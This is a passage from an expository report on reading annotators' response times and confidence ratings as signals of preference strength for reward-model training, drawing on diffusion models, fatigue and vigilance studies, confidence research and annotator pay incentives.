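Differences between people are easier to deal with because they are fairly stable. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* fitted diffusion models to several collections of laboratory tasks. In nearly all of them, people who set a high boundary in one task tended to do so in the others. Non-decision times were at least moderately consistent across tasks in most of the collections. Rubinstein (2013), in *Response time and decision making*, also found that sorting people into slow and fast responders was sometimes more useful than the standard ways of classifying them.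 Adjusting for each annotator therefore corrects for a real difference between people, though that difference includes caution as well as reading speed.

Practice makes people faster over a session. Campbell and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which the time per choice generally dropped as respondents went on. An annotator might speed up because she has learned the layout, become less careful, or become better at spotting what matters. Suppose she starts with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1, and her mean response time then falls by 0.3 time units. The table shows three changes that would each produce this drop.

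| What changes | Chooses preferred option before | Chooses preferred option after |
|---|---|---|
| Non-decision time falls by 0.3 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Boundary falls from 1 to 0.74 | 88.1% | 81.4% |
| Drift rises from 1 to 2.1 | 88.1% | 98.5% |

Her average time is the same in all three cases, but her choices differ. If her late answers to repeated pairs agree with her careful earlier judgments as often as before, the speed-up probably comes from faster reading and clicking. Some of the agreement may come from remembering the first answer, so the two showings of each pair should be far apart.

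### What fatigue does to drift and caution

Fatigue can make people faster or slower, depending on which part of the model it changes. Lin, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*, tested 686 people in four studies, each with two sessions about a week apart. One session began with 5 to 20 minutes of a counting task that became harder whenever the participant succeeded, and the other began with a five-minute wildlife video. In both sessions, participants then did a Stroop task, in which they saw the name of a color and had to identify the color of its letters, which sometimes differed.

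Participants reported far more fatigue after counting than after the video (4.9 versus 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 7), but the effect on their decisions was much smaller. When Lin and colleagues fitted a simple DDM to each person's answers, the boundary was 0.15 standard deviations lower after counting, which means people had become slightly less cautious. The drift was not clearly different.

Drift also fell a little in only two of the four studies, those with the longest counting tasks (15 and 20 minutes), and even there statistical tests slightly favored no effect. Those two took place in a laboratory and the others online, so the longer effort is not the only possible explanation. An annotator who works for three hours is well outside the range these studies covered.

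Performance looks different when researchers track it throughout the main task. *Time-Evolving Psychological Processes Over Repeated Decisions* (Gunawan, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed three experiments, including one in which people judged several hundred times which way a cloud of dots was moving. In that experiment, accuracy fell from about 90 percent to just above 80 percent over the session, while response times became longer and more variable. The drop in accuracy was as large as the effect of instructing people to be careful or quick. A lower decision boundary can't explain these changes, because it would have made people faster. The changes also differed between participants, with accuracy falling for one, holding steady for another and rising for a third.

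To explain the changes, Gunawan and colleagues used the linear ballistic accumulator, a relative of the DDM. This model accumulates evidence for each option separately and chooses the first option whose evidence reaches a threshold. The researchers found more support for parameters that switch between two states, such as on-task and off-task, than for parameters that follow a smooth trend over the session or change irregularly from one block of trials to the next.

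Subtracting an average fatigue effect can distort individual response times. Suppose that late in a session, an annotator is off-task in one comparison out of five and takes 20 seconds longer on those comparisons. Her late responses are then 4 seconds slower on average. If an analyst subtracts 4 seconds from all of them, a near-tie that she considered attentively for 10 seconds is recorded as taking 6, close to the time she would take when she has a strong preference. The off-task responses are still 16 seconds too long.

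Most other evidence on time on task comes from vigilance experiments, in which people watch for rare signals or withhold a habitual response. In *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, the mean time for correct responses rose from 637 to 686 milliseconds over 40 minutes, and participants became worse at telling signals from non-signals and more reluctant to report a signal. According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, some researchers attribute much of the usual decline in performance to this kind of reluctance, which they link to motivation and effort, and less of it to a loss of sensitivity.

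An 18-minute experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* fits that view. Sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback but by only 0.40 when participants received regular feedback. A company can't tell annotators whether their preferences are correct, but it could give feedback on a few comparisons with a known answer, such as a pair of database answers where one has already failed a test.

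Fatigue may also affect hard comparisons more than easy ones. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, accuracy at withholding a response fell from 59 to 50 percent over four blocks of a demanding task, but stayed at about 65 percent in an easier version. If the same happens with text, a tired annotator will still notice that one thank-you note is rude, but her drift on the database answers will fall towards zero. Hard pairs will then look more like near-ties late in the day than in the morning.

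An annotator may be tired even if their response times are stable. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, participants performed a drone-operation task on two days while also responding to a separate signal. Their responses slowed over the second day but not the first, perhaps because the main task was getting easier as they learned it on the first day. According to earlier research summarized in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, vigilance typically declines within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15. Breaks about every 20 minutes would be a reasonable starting point for annotation, but the right interval may be longer because comparing texts is less dull than monitoring a display for rare signals.

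### Are fast answers more random?

An annotator who answers the phone in the middle of a comparison adds minutes to her response time that have nothing to do with the options. In the model, this delay is part of non-decision time. An annotator who clicks without reading takes almost no time, which corresponds in the model to a short non-decision time, a drift near zero and a very low boundary. The usual worry is that annotators skip the text, particularly when they are paid to answer surveys.

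There is some basis for it. Rubinstein found that short response times were closely associated with clearly mistaken choices, and Henninger and Plieninger (2020) note that survey researchers have linked fast responses to low motivation. Stated-preference surveys provide better evidence. They ask people to choose between described goods, often with prices, to find out what they would pay for each feature. These tasks resemble annotation more than judging dots does, because respondents have to read and compare several features.

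*Are Fast Responses More Random?* (Börger, 2016) found, in a survey about an offshore wind farm in the UK, that people who took longer made less random choices, but only up to a point. Extremely long response times went with more randomness. Both patterns remained after Börger controlled for how certain people said they were, so response times added information that stated confidence did not. Longer times also made his willingness-to-pay estimates more precise without systematically changing them.

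Campbell and colleagues found that slow respondents made noisier choices than fast ones, the reverse of what they had expected. They asked 592 members of a Danish internet panel to make 12 choices between jars of honey. Respondents averaged 25 seconds per choice, though almost a fifth averaged under 15 seconds and a few took about two and a half minutes. The researchers sorted people by total time, then fitted many models that allowed for differences in taste, noise and which options people considered. Averaged over these models, 19 percent of the fastest fifth were noisier than the reference group, compared with 28 percent of the slowest fifth.

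One explanation they offer is that the slowest respondents were doing something else at the same time, but they could not check this because their survey recorded only clicks. If they are right, the two studies are compatible, because Börger's survey would have had more people in the range where extra time means extra care, and the Danish survey more in the range where it means distraction. Both studies warn against treating a long response time as a sign of thoroughness. However, the Danish result compares slow people with faster ones, so it leaves open whether a given person's slow choices are noisier than her fast ones.

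How random people's choices appear also depends on what else the model allows to vary. When Campbell and colleagues let only noise differ between people, 25 to 30 percent of respondents seemed to be choosing at random. Models that let tastes differ instead fitted much better, so some of those respondents may have had different tastes in honey. A company that fires annotators whose choices look random could therefore be firing people who disagree with the majority.

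Mild distraction is harder to detect than a phone call, because it may leave average times unchanged. *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* applies the DDM to short surveys that people answer during daily life, and notes that one circumstance can both lengthen and shorten response times. Suppose an annotator half-listens to a meeting while she works. Her drift falls from 1 to 0.5, which slows her down, but she also lowers her boundary from 1 to 0.9, which speeds her up. Her mean decision time stays at 0.76 time units, while the share of choices that match her preference drops from 88 to 71 percent. A log of window changes would not show this distraction, or a deliberate wait with the window open.

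### Cleaning the times without removing the hard comparisons

The simplest correction is to exclude response times beyond a cut-off. Lin and colleagues dropped all responses under 250 milliseconds and those more than three median absolute deviations from the person's median in each condition. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance from the median, and a few extreme values barely affect it. The second rule removed about 5 percent of trials in each study, and keeping the outliers did not change the main conclusions. But their task gave people at most two seconds to respond, which limited how long any distraction could appear to last.

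With text, a minimum response time is easy to justify. Nobody reads 400 words in 10 seconds, so an annotator who answers that fast has skipped most of them. She may still have seen enough to choose, for instance if one answer is in the wrong language, so a careful team will check such pairs before discarding the choices.

An upper cut-off does more damage, since near-ties and hard comparisons take longest even when the annotator is paying attention. In the example from the beginning, with reading time already removed, dropping every decision longer than 15 seconds removes only 1.4 percent of the answers for the strong preference but almost 20 percent for the near-tie. The mean for the near-tie falls from 9.9 to 6.7 seconds, and the gap between the two means shrinks from 5.0 seconds to 2.1. No one in this example was distracted, so the cut-off removed only signal. Campbell and colleagues had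 concluded from an earlier survey of anglers that finding the right thresholds was "fraught with difficulty", and they used none in the honey study.

Another approach is to keep all the answers and fit a regression to the logarithm of response time, with an effect for each annotator and one for text length. Logarithms reduce the influence of extreme values and suit differences that multiply, as when one person takes 1.5 times as long over everything. But response time is the sum of reading time and decision time. In the table of reading speeds, moving from a strong preference to a near-tie adds 5 seconds for both annotators, but on a logarithmic scale the change is nearly one and a half times as large for the fast reader, so she will appear to distinguish more sharply between the two pairs. Applying the logarithm only to decision time avoids this.

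The regression can also remove part of the signal the analyst wants to measure. If long answers are harder to compare, the length adjustment removes some of that difficulty along with the reading time, and a hard 800-word pair ends up with an ordinary adjusted time. Similarly, if one annotator cares more than her colleagues about nearly every comparison, the annotator adjustment removes that difference. Trials that measure reading speed without asking for a preference give a better length adjustment, because their times don't include decision time.

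Comparing times only within strata, groups of similar comparisons, requires fewer assumptions. The analyst uses just the order of the times in each stratum, so it doesn't matter whether reading speed adds to the decision time or multiplies it, or whether the longest time is one minute or twenty. A distraction still puts an answer in the wrong place in the order. Grouping by annotator is not enough if text length varies within the group, as the example with the 17 words showed. ResponseRank's simulations didn't test this problem because they changed the speed of all comparisons in a stratum by the same factor. Narrower strata solve it but contain fewer comparisons. Comparing only within strata also discards any information about whether one stratum's preferences were stronger overall than another's.

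Mixture models estimate how likely each response time is to be contaminated. They treat each time as coming either from an attentive decision or from something else, such as a distraction. Suppose 5 percent of decision-stage times come from distractions, which are equally likely to produce any time up to 60 seconds, and an annotator takes 30 seconds. The probability that she was distracted is 19 percent if the pair is a near-tie with a drift of 0.2, but 96 percent if she has a strong preference with a drift of 2.

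The model needs an estimate of drift strength to determine whether a long response time reflects distraction, and that estimate often has to come from the response times themselves. If it assumes the same strong drift for every pair, it will classify slow, attentive answers to near-ties as distractions and remove almost as many of them as a cut-off would. Several answers to the same pair help, because distraction is a less likely explanation for a long time if other attentive annotators were also slow. An annotator's neighboring answers help too if lapses in attention tend to span several answers, which the switching model of Gunawan and colleagues allows for.

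A good log reduces the need for most of these corrections. If it shows that the annotator left the window for three minutes, the analyst can discard the time without estimating anything and still keep the choice. ResponseRank, for example, treats a comparison without a usable time as an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison. For long times with no such explanation, it is safer to run the analysis both with and without them, as Lin and colleagues did, and to check which pairs they came from. If most of them came from a few pairs, the annotators were probably not distracted, and those pairs deserve a closer look.

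## Asking for confidence and interpreting the answer

If a team can't tell from the log why annotators are slow on a pair, it can ask them. What the team learns depends on how it words the question, because a single rating scale often combines three questions: how much better the chosen option is, how sure the annotator is that she chose the option she prefers, and how well she understood both options.

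*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had 31 annotators compare pairs of computer-generated music pieces, choosing once for how well the pieces followed the instructions and once for how good they sounded. The annotators rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. For sound, the guidelines define confidence as the perceived "quality gap", so the score measures stated strength of preference. For instructions, a score of 1 means that the instructions were highly ambiguous or that the two pieces were indistinguishable. A 1 can therefore come from a hard comparison or from a near-tie, and later analysis of the scores cannot separate the two.

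Confidence was lower when the two criteria favored different pieces. On those votes it averaged about 3.2 for instructions and 3.3 for sound, compared with 3.7 for both when the criteria agreed. Trading one criterion off against another makes a comparison harder, which could explain the drop. But a piece that wins on one criterion and loses on the other may also win by a smaller margin, which would lower the confidence ratings in the same way.

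### Questions that separate a near-tie from a hard comparison

Suppose an annotator has finished weighing a pair, and her remaining beliefs about the utility difference follow a normal distribution. For the thank-you notes, it has a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.1, since she knows that they are nearly equal. For the database answers, it has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, since she suspects that one of them is badly wrong but has only a slight idea which. If she reports her beliefs accurately, she will give these answers:

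| Question | Thank-you notes | Database answers |
|---|---|---|
| How sure are you that the one you chose is better? | 60% | 60% |
| What is your best guess of how much better it is? | 0.025 units | 1 unit |
| How sure are you that the two are about equally good (within 0.2 units)? | 95% | 4% |
| If you could test both, how big a difference would you expect to find, in either direction? | 0.08 units | 3.3 units |

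The usual confidence question gets the same answer for both pairs. A person can be certain that two options are equal and still report low confidence that she picked the better one, because neither is much better. The best guess does differ between the pairs, but annotators don't report utilities in units, and someone who guesses 1 but is very unsure could easily answer "slightly better". The last two questions separate the pairs most clearly because they are about the size of the difference, regardless of which option is better.

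None of these questions helps if she overlooked the command that deletes the customer records. A question about her own reading, such as "Did you check every step of both answers?", is more likely to reveal this, because she can truthfully say no without knowing what she missed.

A person who understands the options well may still find them hard to compare because they have to trade features off against each other, as with the flats. So asking people whether they understand the options can reveal one source of difficulty, but a yes doesn't rule out the others.

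### Forced choices, ties and sliders

The answers available to annotators also affect what an analyst can infer. A forced choice between two options records even a faint preference, but annotators have to answer near-ties and hard comparisons almost at random. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) notes that people may answer less consistently when they are indifferent, and that other robotics researchers have therefore added an "About Equal" answer. The learner treats options marked this way as having about the same utility.

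That is correct for the thank-you notes. But if an annotator chooses "about equal" for the database answers because she can't tell which is better, the learner will draw a false conclusion. If forced to choose, she would at least have picked the working answer 60 percent of the time.

People may also disagree about how small a difference counts as a tie. For this reason, Ma and colleagues removed ties when they used votes from Music Arena, a website where visitors compare music generators. After they also removed "both bad" votes and failed generations, 1,340 of 2,800 records remained. Removing ties avoids the problem of different thresholds, but testing a reward model only on the remaining pairs doesn't measure whether it can recognize a near-tie.

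Some menus include an option for comparisons that the annotator can't make. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to compare language models' answers while looking at a reference answer, and to choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". In 1,500 comparisons, annotators chose "Tie" 36.5 percent of the time and "Both bad / cannot judge" 8.3 percent of the time. The last option again combines two situations, since two equally wrong answers are a near-tie, while an item that nobody can judge is a hard comparison. Sun and colleagues counted both "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge" as half a win for each side. This is reasonable for their purpose of ranking whole systems, but a reward model trained on those half-wins would learn that the unjudgeable pairs are equal.

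A slider records finer differences, but its middle position is as ambiguous as "about equal". An annotator may leave it there because she sees no difference or because she cannot tell which option is better.

To separate indifference from difficulty, a team can start with a forced choice, so that the software still records a decision time and any faint preference. The next screen offers three statements: "The one I chose is better", "They are about equally good" and "One may be much better, but I can't tell which". The learner can treat the second as evidence of a small utility difference. If an annotator picks the third, the team can give the pair to someone with more time or expertise. Annotators might use the third statement to avoid work, so the team should compare how often each of them chooses it on the same pairs.

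### What confidence tracks in choices between snacks

*Sources of confidence in value-based choice* points out that most knowledge about confidence comes from perceptual tasks. For preferences, snack experiments again provide a separate measure of how much people value each option.

De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence in value-based choice*, analyzed data from 20 hungry participants who chose between snacks in a brain scanner. Each of 170 pairs appeared twice. After every choice, participants had 3.5 seconds to rate on a slider how confident they were that the choice "was the right one for you". Afterwards they bid up to £3 for each snack in an auction that rewarded honest bids.

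The absolute difference between the two bids explained an average of only 17.7 percent of the variance in confidence. But participants chose the snack with the higher bid more reliably when they were confident, and adding confidence to a model of their choices significantly improved its fit for 19 of the 20. They also reversed 14.7 percent of their choices when a pair came up again. On a scale from 0 to 500, their initial confidence averaged 211 for the choices they later reversed and 340 for those they repeated. Lower confidence was still associated with reversals when the researchers controlled for the difference between the bids.

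To explain these results, De Martino and colleagues used a race model, which accumulates evidence for each snack separately, as the linear ballistic accumulator does. In the model, confidence depends on how far behind the losing snack's evidence is when the other snack wins. Noise can change this gap from one choice to the next, even for the same pair, so confidence is only loosely related to the difference in value. The model also correctly predicted that people would be faster and more accurate when they were more confident.

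However, confidence depended partly on the pair itself. For 19 of the 20 participants, confidence on the first showing of a pair was related to confidence on the second, even after allowing for the difference between their bids for the two snacks. Some pairs may have been harder to compare than others with the same difference in value. But a slightly inaccurate bid could have produced the same pattern, because it would have made the recorded difference wrong on both showings. The wording of the confidence question also leaves some doubt, because someone indifferent between two snacks could truthfully report high confidence if she thought either was right for her, or low confidence if she wasn't sure she had picked the better one.

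In *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, Lee and Coricelli (2020) had participants rate how pleased they would be to eat each snack on its own, and then answer "How sure are you about that?" on a six-point scale. In a separate task, participants chose between pairs of snacks and answered "Are you sure about your choice?"

Asking about options one at a time makes it easier to separate indifference from difficulty. If a person gives two snacks the same middling rating and is sure of both, she is probably indifferent. If she is unsure of both, one snack may be much better than the other. Lee and Coricelli found that participants were sure of some middling ratings and unsure of others, but were almost always sure of very high and very low ratings.

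Stated certainty had some validity. In the first study, 37 students rated 200 snacks three times each, without knowing that the snacks would be repeated. The researchers excluded 11 students for not doing the task properly. The remaining students' ratings varied less for snacks they had felt sure about, but the typical correlation between certainty and variability was modest (−0.245).

In the second study, 50 people recruited online chose between 100 pairs of snacks, and the researchers analyzed data from 44 of these people. Confidence in a choice was 0.28 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in the difference between the two snacks' ratings. The corresponding increase in confidence was only 0.07 for certainty about the two ratings, or 0.13 for certainty about the chosen snack alone. Choices seemed more consistent with the ratings when certainty was high, but this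 could have been chance (p = 0.108). The researchers paired snacks of similar value and left out those that people disagreed about most, so effects might be larger for more varied options.

Response times were shorter when the ratings differed more, but they had no clear relation to certainty. Stated confidence in this experiment therefore weakly reflected a kind of difficulty that response times did not.

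How good the options are may also affect confidence. In experiments where people learn by trial and error which options pay, *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* found that confidence depended on both the difference in value and the value of the chosen option. If this carries over to text, annotators will be less confident choosing between two bad answers than between two good ones, even if the utility difference is the same.

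### Cognitive uncertainty and weaker responses

The economics paper *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) studies how unsure people are about which decision is best for them, which is different from being unsure how things will turn out. Someone may be certain that a lottery ticket is worth its price and still expect to lose.

*Note on When are Decisions Improvable* gives the wording of a 2024 version of the question for choices between a safe payment and a lottery. After choosing, people give a percentage in answer to "How certain are you that choosing X is actually your best decision", given their preferences and the available information. A comprehension check makes sure they aren't rating their chances of winning. Annotators would need a similar check, since someone comparing two medical answers could confuse doubt about her choice with doubt about whether the patient will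 recover.

Enke and Graeber found that people who are more uncertain respond less to the probabilities they face. For example, a person who is unsure how to value lotteries may offer too much for a ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning and too little for one with a 90 percent chance. Her offers are *attenuated*, meaning that they vary less than they should and stay closer to some intermediate value. Attenuation occurred both when people were already uncertain and when the experimenters made the problem complex. In a 2019 draft, Enke and Graeber reported the same pattern in choices under risk and ambiguity, in belief updating and in survey expectations. They also experimentally varied people's uncertainty and their likely default answer, which gives evidence that uncertainty causes the attenuation.

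Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) summarize the model behind these results: thinking about a problem gives a noisy idea of the best response, and people who have trouble with it put more weight on a mental default. A simple version works as follows. Before reading two answers, an annotator expects a utility difference of zero, with a standard deviation of 2. Reading them gives her an impression of the difference that is right on average but noisy. Her best estimate is then her impression multiplied by

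λ = 2² / (2² + noise variance).

Suppose the database answers differ by 4 units and her impression has a noise variance of 16. Then λ is 0.2, and she reports a difference of 0.8 on average. For an easier pair that differs by 1 unit, with a noise variance of 1, λ is 0.8 and she again reports 0.8 on average. She would call both preferences "slight", although one is four times as strong. If annotators behave this way, stated strength has the same problem as choices and response times, because a low rating can mean a small difference or a difficult comparison.

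Her confidence can help tell the two pairs apart. With an estimate of 0.8 for each, she would be 67 percent sure of the direction for the database answers and 81 percent sure for the easier pair. An analyst who knows her scale and her expectations can use the two ratings together to work out λ for each pair, then divide 0.8 by λ to recover 4 units for the database answers and 1 unit for the easier pair. But dividing by the database answers' λ of 0.2 multiplies any error in the rating by five, so the correction is least reliable for hard comparisons, which need the largest correction.

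### How ratings enter a learner

A Bradley–Terry learner adjusts its scores to minimize a loss that is high when the scores make the recorded choices unlikely. Let d be the score of the chosen option minus that of the other, and let P be the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice. With an ordinary *hard label*, the loss is −ln P. With a *soft label* q, such as 0.7 for a person who is 70 percent confident, it is

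−q · ln P − (1 − q) · ln(1 − P).

| d | P | Loss with hard label | Loss with 70% label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.847 | 70.0% | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 1.218 |

The loss with a hard label always falls as the score difference grows, while the loss with a 70 percent label is lowest at a difference of 0.847. That is the right difference if the annotator has a weak preference and would choose the same option 70 percent of the time. But suppose she is 70 percent confident because the comparison is hard, and the true difference is 4. The soft-label loss at 4 is 1.218, which is twice the loss at 0.847 and higher than the loss for equal scores, so training will pull the scores away from the truth. A hard label for the correct option would have left them almost unchanged.

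Hard labels also give a wrong estimate if many annotators judge the pair and 30 percent choose the worse option, because the estimated difference is then also 0.847. Soft labels make the error worse. If everyone reports 70 percent confidence, the better option gets a label of 0.7 from 70 percent of annotators and 0.3 from the rest, for an average of 0.58, and the estimated difference falls to 0.32. This counts the same doubt twice, once in the annotators' disagreement and once in their confidence.

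Another option is to keep the hard label and multiply its loss by a weight, such as 2c − 1, where c is the stated confidence. A guess then gets no weight and a certain choice gets full weight. If all the annotators are equally confident, the best-fit estimate for a single pair stays at 0.847, but the pair has less influence on scores that it shares with other pairs. If the 70 percent who choose correctly report 80 percent confidence and the others report 65 percent, their weights are 0.6 and 0.3, and the estimate rises to 1.54.

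Giving low-confidence choices less weight is suitable when the low confidence comes from difficulty, because an uncertain choice is then weak evidence. It is less suitable for near-ties. If an annotator has carefully established that two notes are equally good, a low weight discards that information, while a soft label near 0.5 would preserve it. Using a confidence rating properly therefore requires knowing whether low confidence reflects difficulty or a near-tie.

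Soft labels can improve accuracy even when the confidence ratings behind them are uninformative. Ma and colleagues trained their music model on labels from a language model, changing every label from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1, and then trained it further on human choices. Accuracy was 77.8 percent for sound and 74.0 percent for instructions, against 75.2 and 71.0 percent without the softening. Since every label was softened equally, the softening added about three points without adding any information about individual comparisons. A team that uses confidence as a soft label should compare its results with those from uniform softening.

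Wilde and colleagues treat ratings as measures of how much two options differ in utility. People compare two movements of a robot, such as two ways of bringing them a drink, and move a slider between −1 and 1. In the model, the slider position is proportional to the utility difference up to a saturation point, beyond which the person moves the slider all the way to the end. If her saturation point is 7 units, a difference of 3.5 gives a position of 0.5. The method estimates each person's saturation point along with her utilities.

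Without noise, the learner can infer from a choice only which option is better, but from a slider position short of the ends it can also infer how much better, relative to the saturation point. Wilde and colleagues prove that, in this noise-free case, the worst possible error is never larger with a slider than with choices on the same questions. Simulations and two studies with people and a real robot suggested that the slider also helped in practice.

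Their model assumes the slider position is equally noisy for every comparison. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 0.7 units for a person whose saturation point is 7. If the database answers differ by 7 units but she leaves the slider at 0.1 because she is unsure, the learner will infer a difference of 0.7 units and treat the true value as nine standard deviations away. If she were also asked how well she could judge the answers, the learner could assume more noise for this comparison and rely on it less.

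### Personal scales, overconfidence and speed

People use the same confidence scale differently. De Martino and colleagues excluded one participant whose confidence hardly varied, and Lee and Coricelli standardized the ratings within each person before estimating effects on confidence. Standardizing makes an annotator who rates everything between 50 and 70 percent comparable to one who stays between 80 and 100. As with response times, it also removes real differences in confidence, for instance if the second annotator is a database engineer and the first is not.

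Overconfidence is harder to correct because it varies between comparisons. In tests with known answers, people tend to be most overconfident on the hardest questions, which psychologists call the *hard–easy effect*. Suppose annotators choose the right database answer 60 percent of the time but report 80 percent confidence. Under the rule above, each choice gets a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.2, so the hard pair has three times the influence it should have.

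A team can check whether stated confidence matches accuracy by using pairs whose outcome is known, such as database answers that an engineer has since run. It should check easy and hard pairs separately. If ratings of 80 percent are right 95 percent of the time on easy pairs and 60 percent on hard ones, a single correction would be wrong for both. Matters of taste have no outcome to check, and the closest substitute is whether people make the same choice again. Even that can mislead, since an annotator who overlooks the same command twice will still be consistent.

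Annotators may also infer their confidence from their own speed. In the race model, people are both quick and confident when the evidence happens to favor one option clearly. But an annotator who notices she has taken a long time may conclude that she is unsure, even if she was slow because the text was long. An analyst who treats her time and her rating as independent evidence will then be overconfident. To test for this, a team could disable the choice buttons for a random number of seconds on some comparisons. If confidence falls as the wait gets longer, annotators are basing their ratings partly on elapsed time.

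Response times can't simply replace confidence ratings. When students in Lee and Coricelli's study rated snacks for the first time, they were slightly faster on those they felt sure about (a correlation of −0.10 between confidence and response time). In the second round there was no clear relation, and in the third they were slightly slower on the snacks they felt sure about (0.08).

### Whether strong preferences last

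Repeating comparisons later shows how reliable a stated strength of preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to personal information about the person and one without. People could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

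| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences were more likely to last, as one would expect, but the evidence is weak. The gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, even before accounting for all these judgments coming from only ten people. Some people who didn't prefer the same answer again may have said "about the same" the second time, which is a smaller change than switching sides.

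People's choices may be less random than 68 percent agreement suggests. If a person independently chooses one answer with probability p each time, she agrees with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68 percent therefore corresponds to p = 0.8, assuming that everyone picked a side both times and that p was the same for every pair. The agreement rates for slight and strong preferences correspond to p of about 0.71 and 0.85, or utility differences of 0.9 and 1.7 under the Bradley–Terry model. By this measure, "much better" indicates about twice the utility difference of "slightly better", and a learner that treated "much better" as nearly certain would overstate the preference.

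In the 12 cases where a strong preference didn't last, the person was not indifferent when she called one answer much better. If she didn't prefer it three days later, she may have misjudged one of the answers, or she may have come to want something different from them. Her first rating and second choice together suggest that the answers were not nearly tied, which neither could suggest alone.

Because agreement was low, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 strong preferences. It predicted 72.8 percent of them correctly. Under the same assumptions as before, a model that always knew which answer a person usually prefers would get about 85 percent, so the reward model could probably have improved. Stated strength can also be kept in the training data as a separate signal, as in experiments on the MultiPref dataset. Removing every slight preference discards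 both near-ties and large differences that people found hard to judge. A follow-up question about how well people could judge the answers would have helped to tell these cases apart.

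## When annotators have reasons to distort their times or ratings

A follow-up question helps only if annotators answer it honestly. Response times have a similar weakness, because an annotator can hurry or wait for reasons unrelated to the options, such as how the company pays her.

### What different kinds of pay reward

Paying annotators per item rewards speed. Suppose a company pays 50 cents per comparison, and an annotator spends 100 seconds reading and 10 seconds deciding. She earns $16.36 an hour. If she halves her decision time, she earns $17.14, but if she skims and halves her reading time, she earns $30. When texts are long, per-item pay therefore mostly encourages annotators to spend less time reading. Skimming lowers signal quality and shortens the response time, so an analyst who interprets short times as strong preferences will overestimate how strong her preferences are on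 the pairs she skimmed.

When the options are short, the annotator has little reading to skip, so she can save time only by lowering her boundary. The table shows the effect of halving it on a pair with a drift of 1.

| | Boundary 1 | Boundary 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses preferred option | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| Mean decision time | 0.762 | 0.231 |
| Drift estimated from choices, assuming a boundary of 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
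| Drift estimated as 2P − 1 over mean time, assuming a boundary of 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drift estimated together with the boundary | 1 | 1 |

The annotator's preference has not changed, but one estimate halves and another doubles. An analyst who combines data from before and after a pay change should therefore estimate a separate boundary for each period.

Pay per hour removes the reason to hurry and may reward waiting. Minimum-time checks also reward waiting. Suppose the interface rejects any decision made in under 10 seconds, and annotators who decide sooner wait until the time is up. In the earlier example, mean decision times become 10.2 seconds for the strong preference and 12.9 for the near-tie, so the gap shrinks from 5.0 seconds to 2.7. About 93 percent of the strong-preference answers arrive at the minimum, so an analyst can't use their times to tell which preference was strongest. A minimum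 time on the reading screens discourages skimming without hiding these differences in decision time.

Ratings are even easier to distort, since changing one takes no time or effort. Under the weighting rule from the previous section, a choice made with 60 percent confidence gets a weight of 0.2 and one with 100 percent gets a weight of 1. An annotator who wants the reward model to match her taste does best by always claiming certainty. If everyone does this, the weights are equal and the ratings are useless. If only a few do, each of their guesses counts five times as much as a guess that an honest colleague rates at 60 percent.

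The company could give every annotator the same total weight to spread over her comparisons, so that claiming certainty on all of them would gain her nothing. But a database engineer who really is sure more often than others would lose her extra influence, and any annotator could still save her weight for pairs on which she expects to be outvoted. Annotators will also learn to report high confidence if low confidence brings up another screen of questions.

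### When other people can see the hesitation

An annotator may try to hide hesitation if they know that others read it as weak preference. Economists have studied people who can see each other's response times, both when they have a reason to disguise those times and when they don't.

Frydman and Krajbich (2022), in *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information*, gave participants no reason to distort their response times. In groups of eight, 72 students took turns guessing which of two equally likely states the computer had picked. Each student saw the earlier guesses in that round and a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time, and earned $1 for a correct guess. When the first few guesses agree, later players often follow them and ignore their own clues, which economists call an *information cascade*. In half of the 30 rounds, students also saw how long each earlier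 player had taken.

In the rounds without displayed times, students who followed the majority took 1.9 seconds on average when their clue agreed with it and 3.9 seconds when it didn't. Their response times therefore showed doubt that couldn't be seen in their guesses, and other students used this information when times were displayed. If a student's clue contradicted the previous guess, she followed the clue about two-thirds of the time after a slow guess but only one-third of the time after a fast one. Without displayed times, the rates were 43 and 38 percent.

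Students took about the same time whether or not others could see how long they took, so there was no sign that they manipulated their times. But each student's pay depended only on her own guess, and she had nothing to gain by misleading the others.

Bargaining gives people a reason to distort their response times. In an experiment from *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023), a seller offered a voucher whose value, between 0 and 100 units, only the buyer knew. If the buyer rejected the first price, the seller made one last offer, with both players' payoffs cut by 20 percent. A slow rejection suggests that the buyer was close to accepting the first price, so the seller has less reason to lower it. Buyers can therefore get a lower second price by rejecting the first one quickly.

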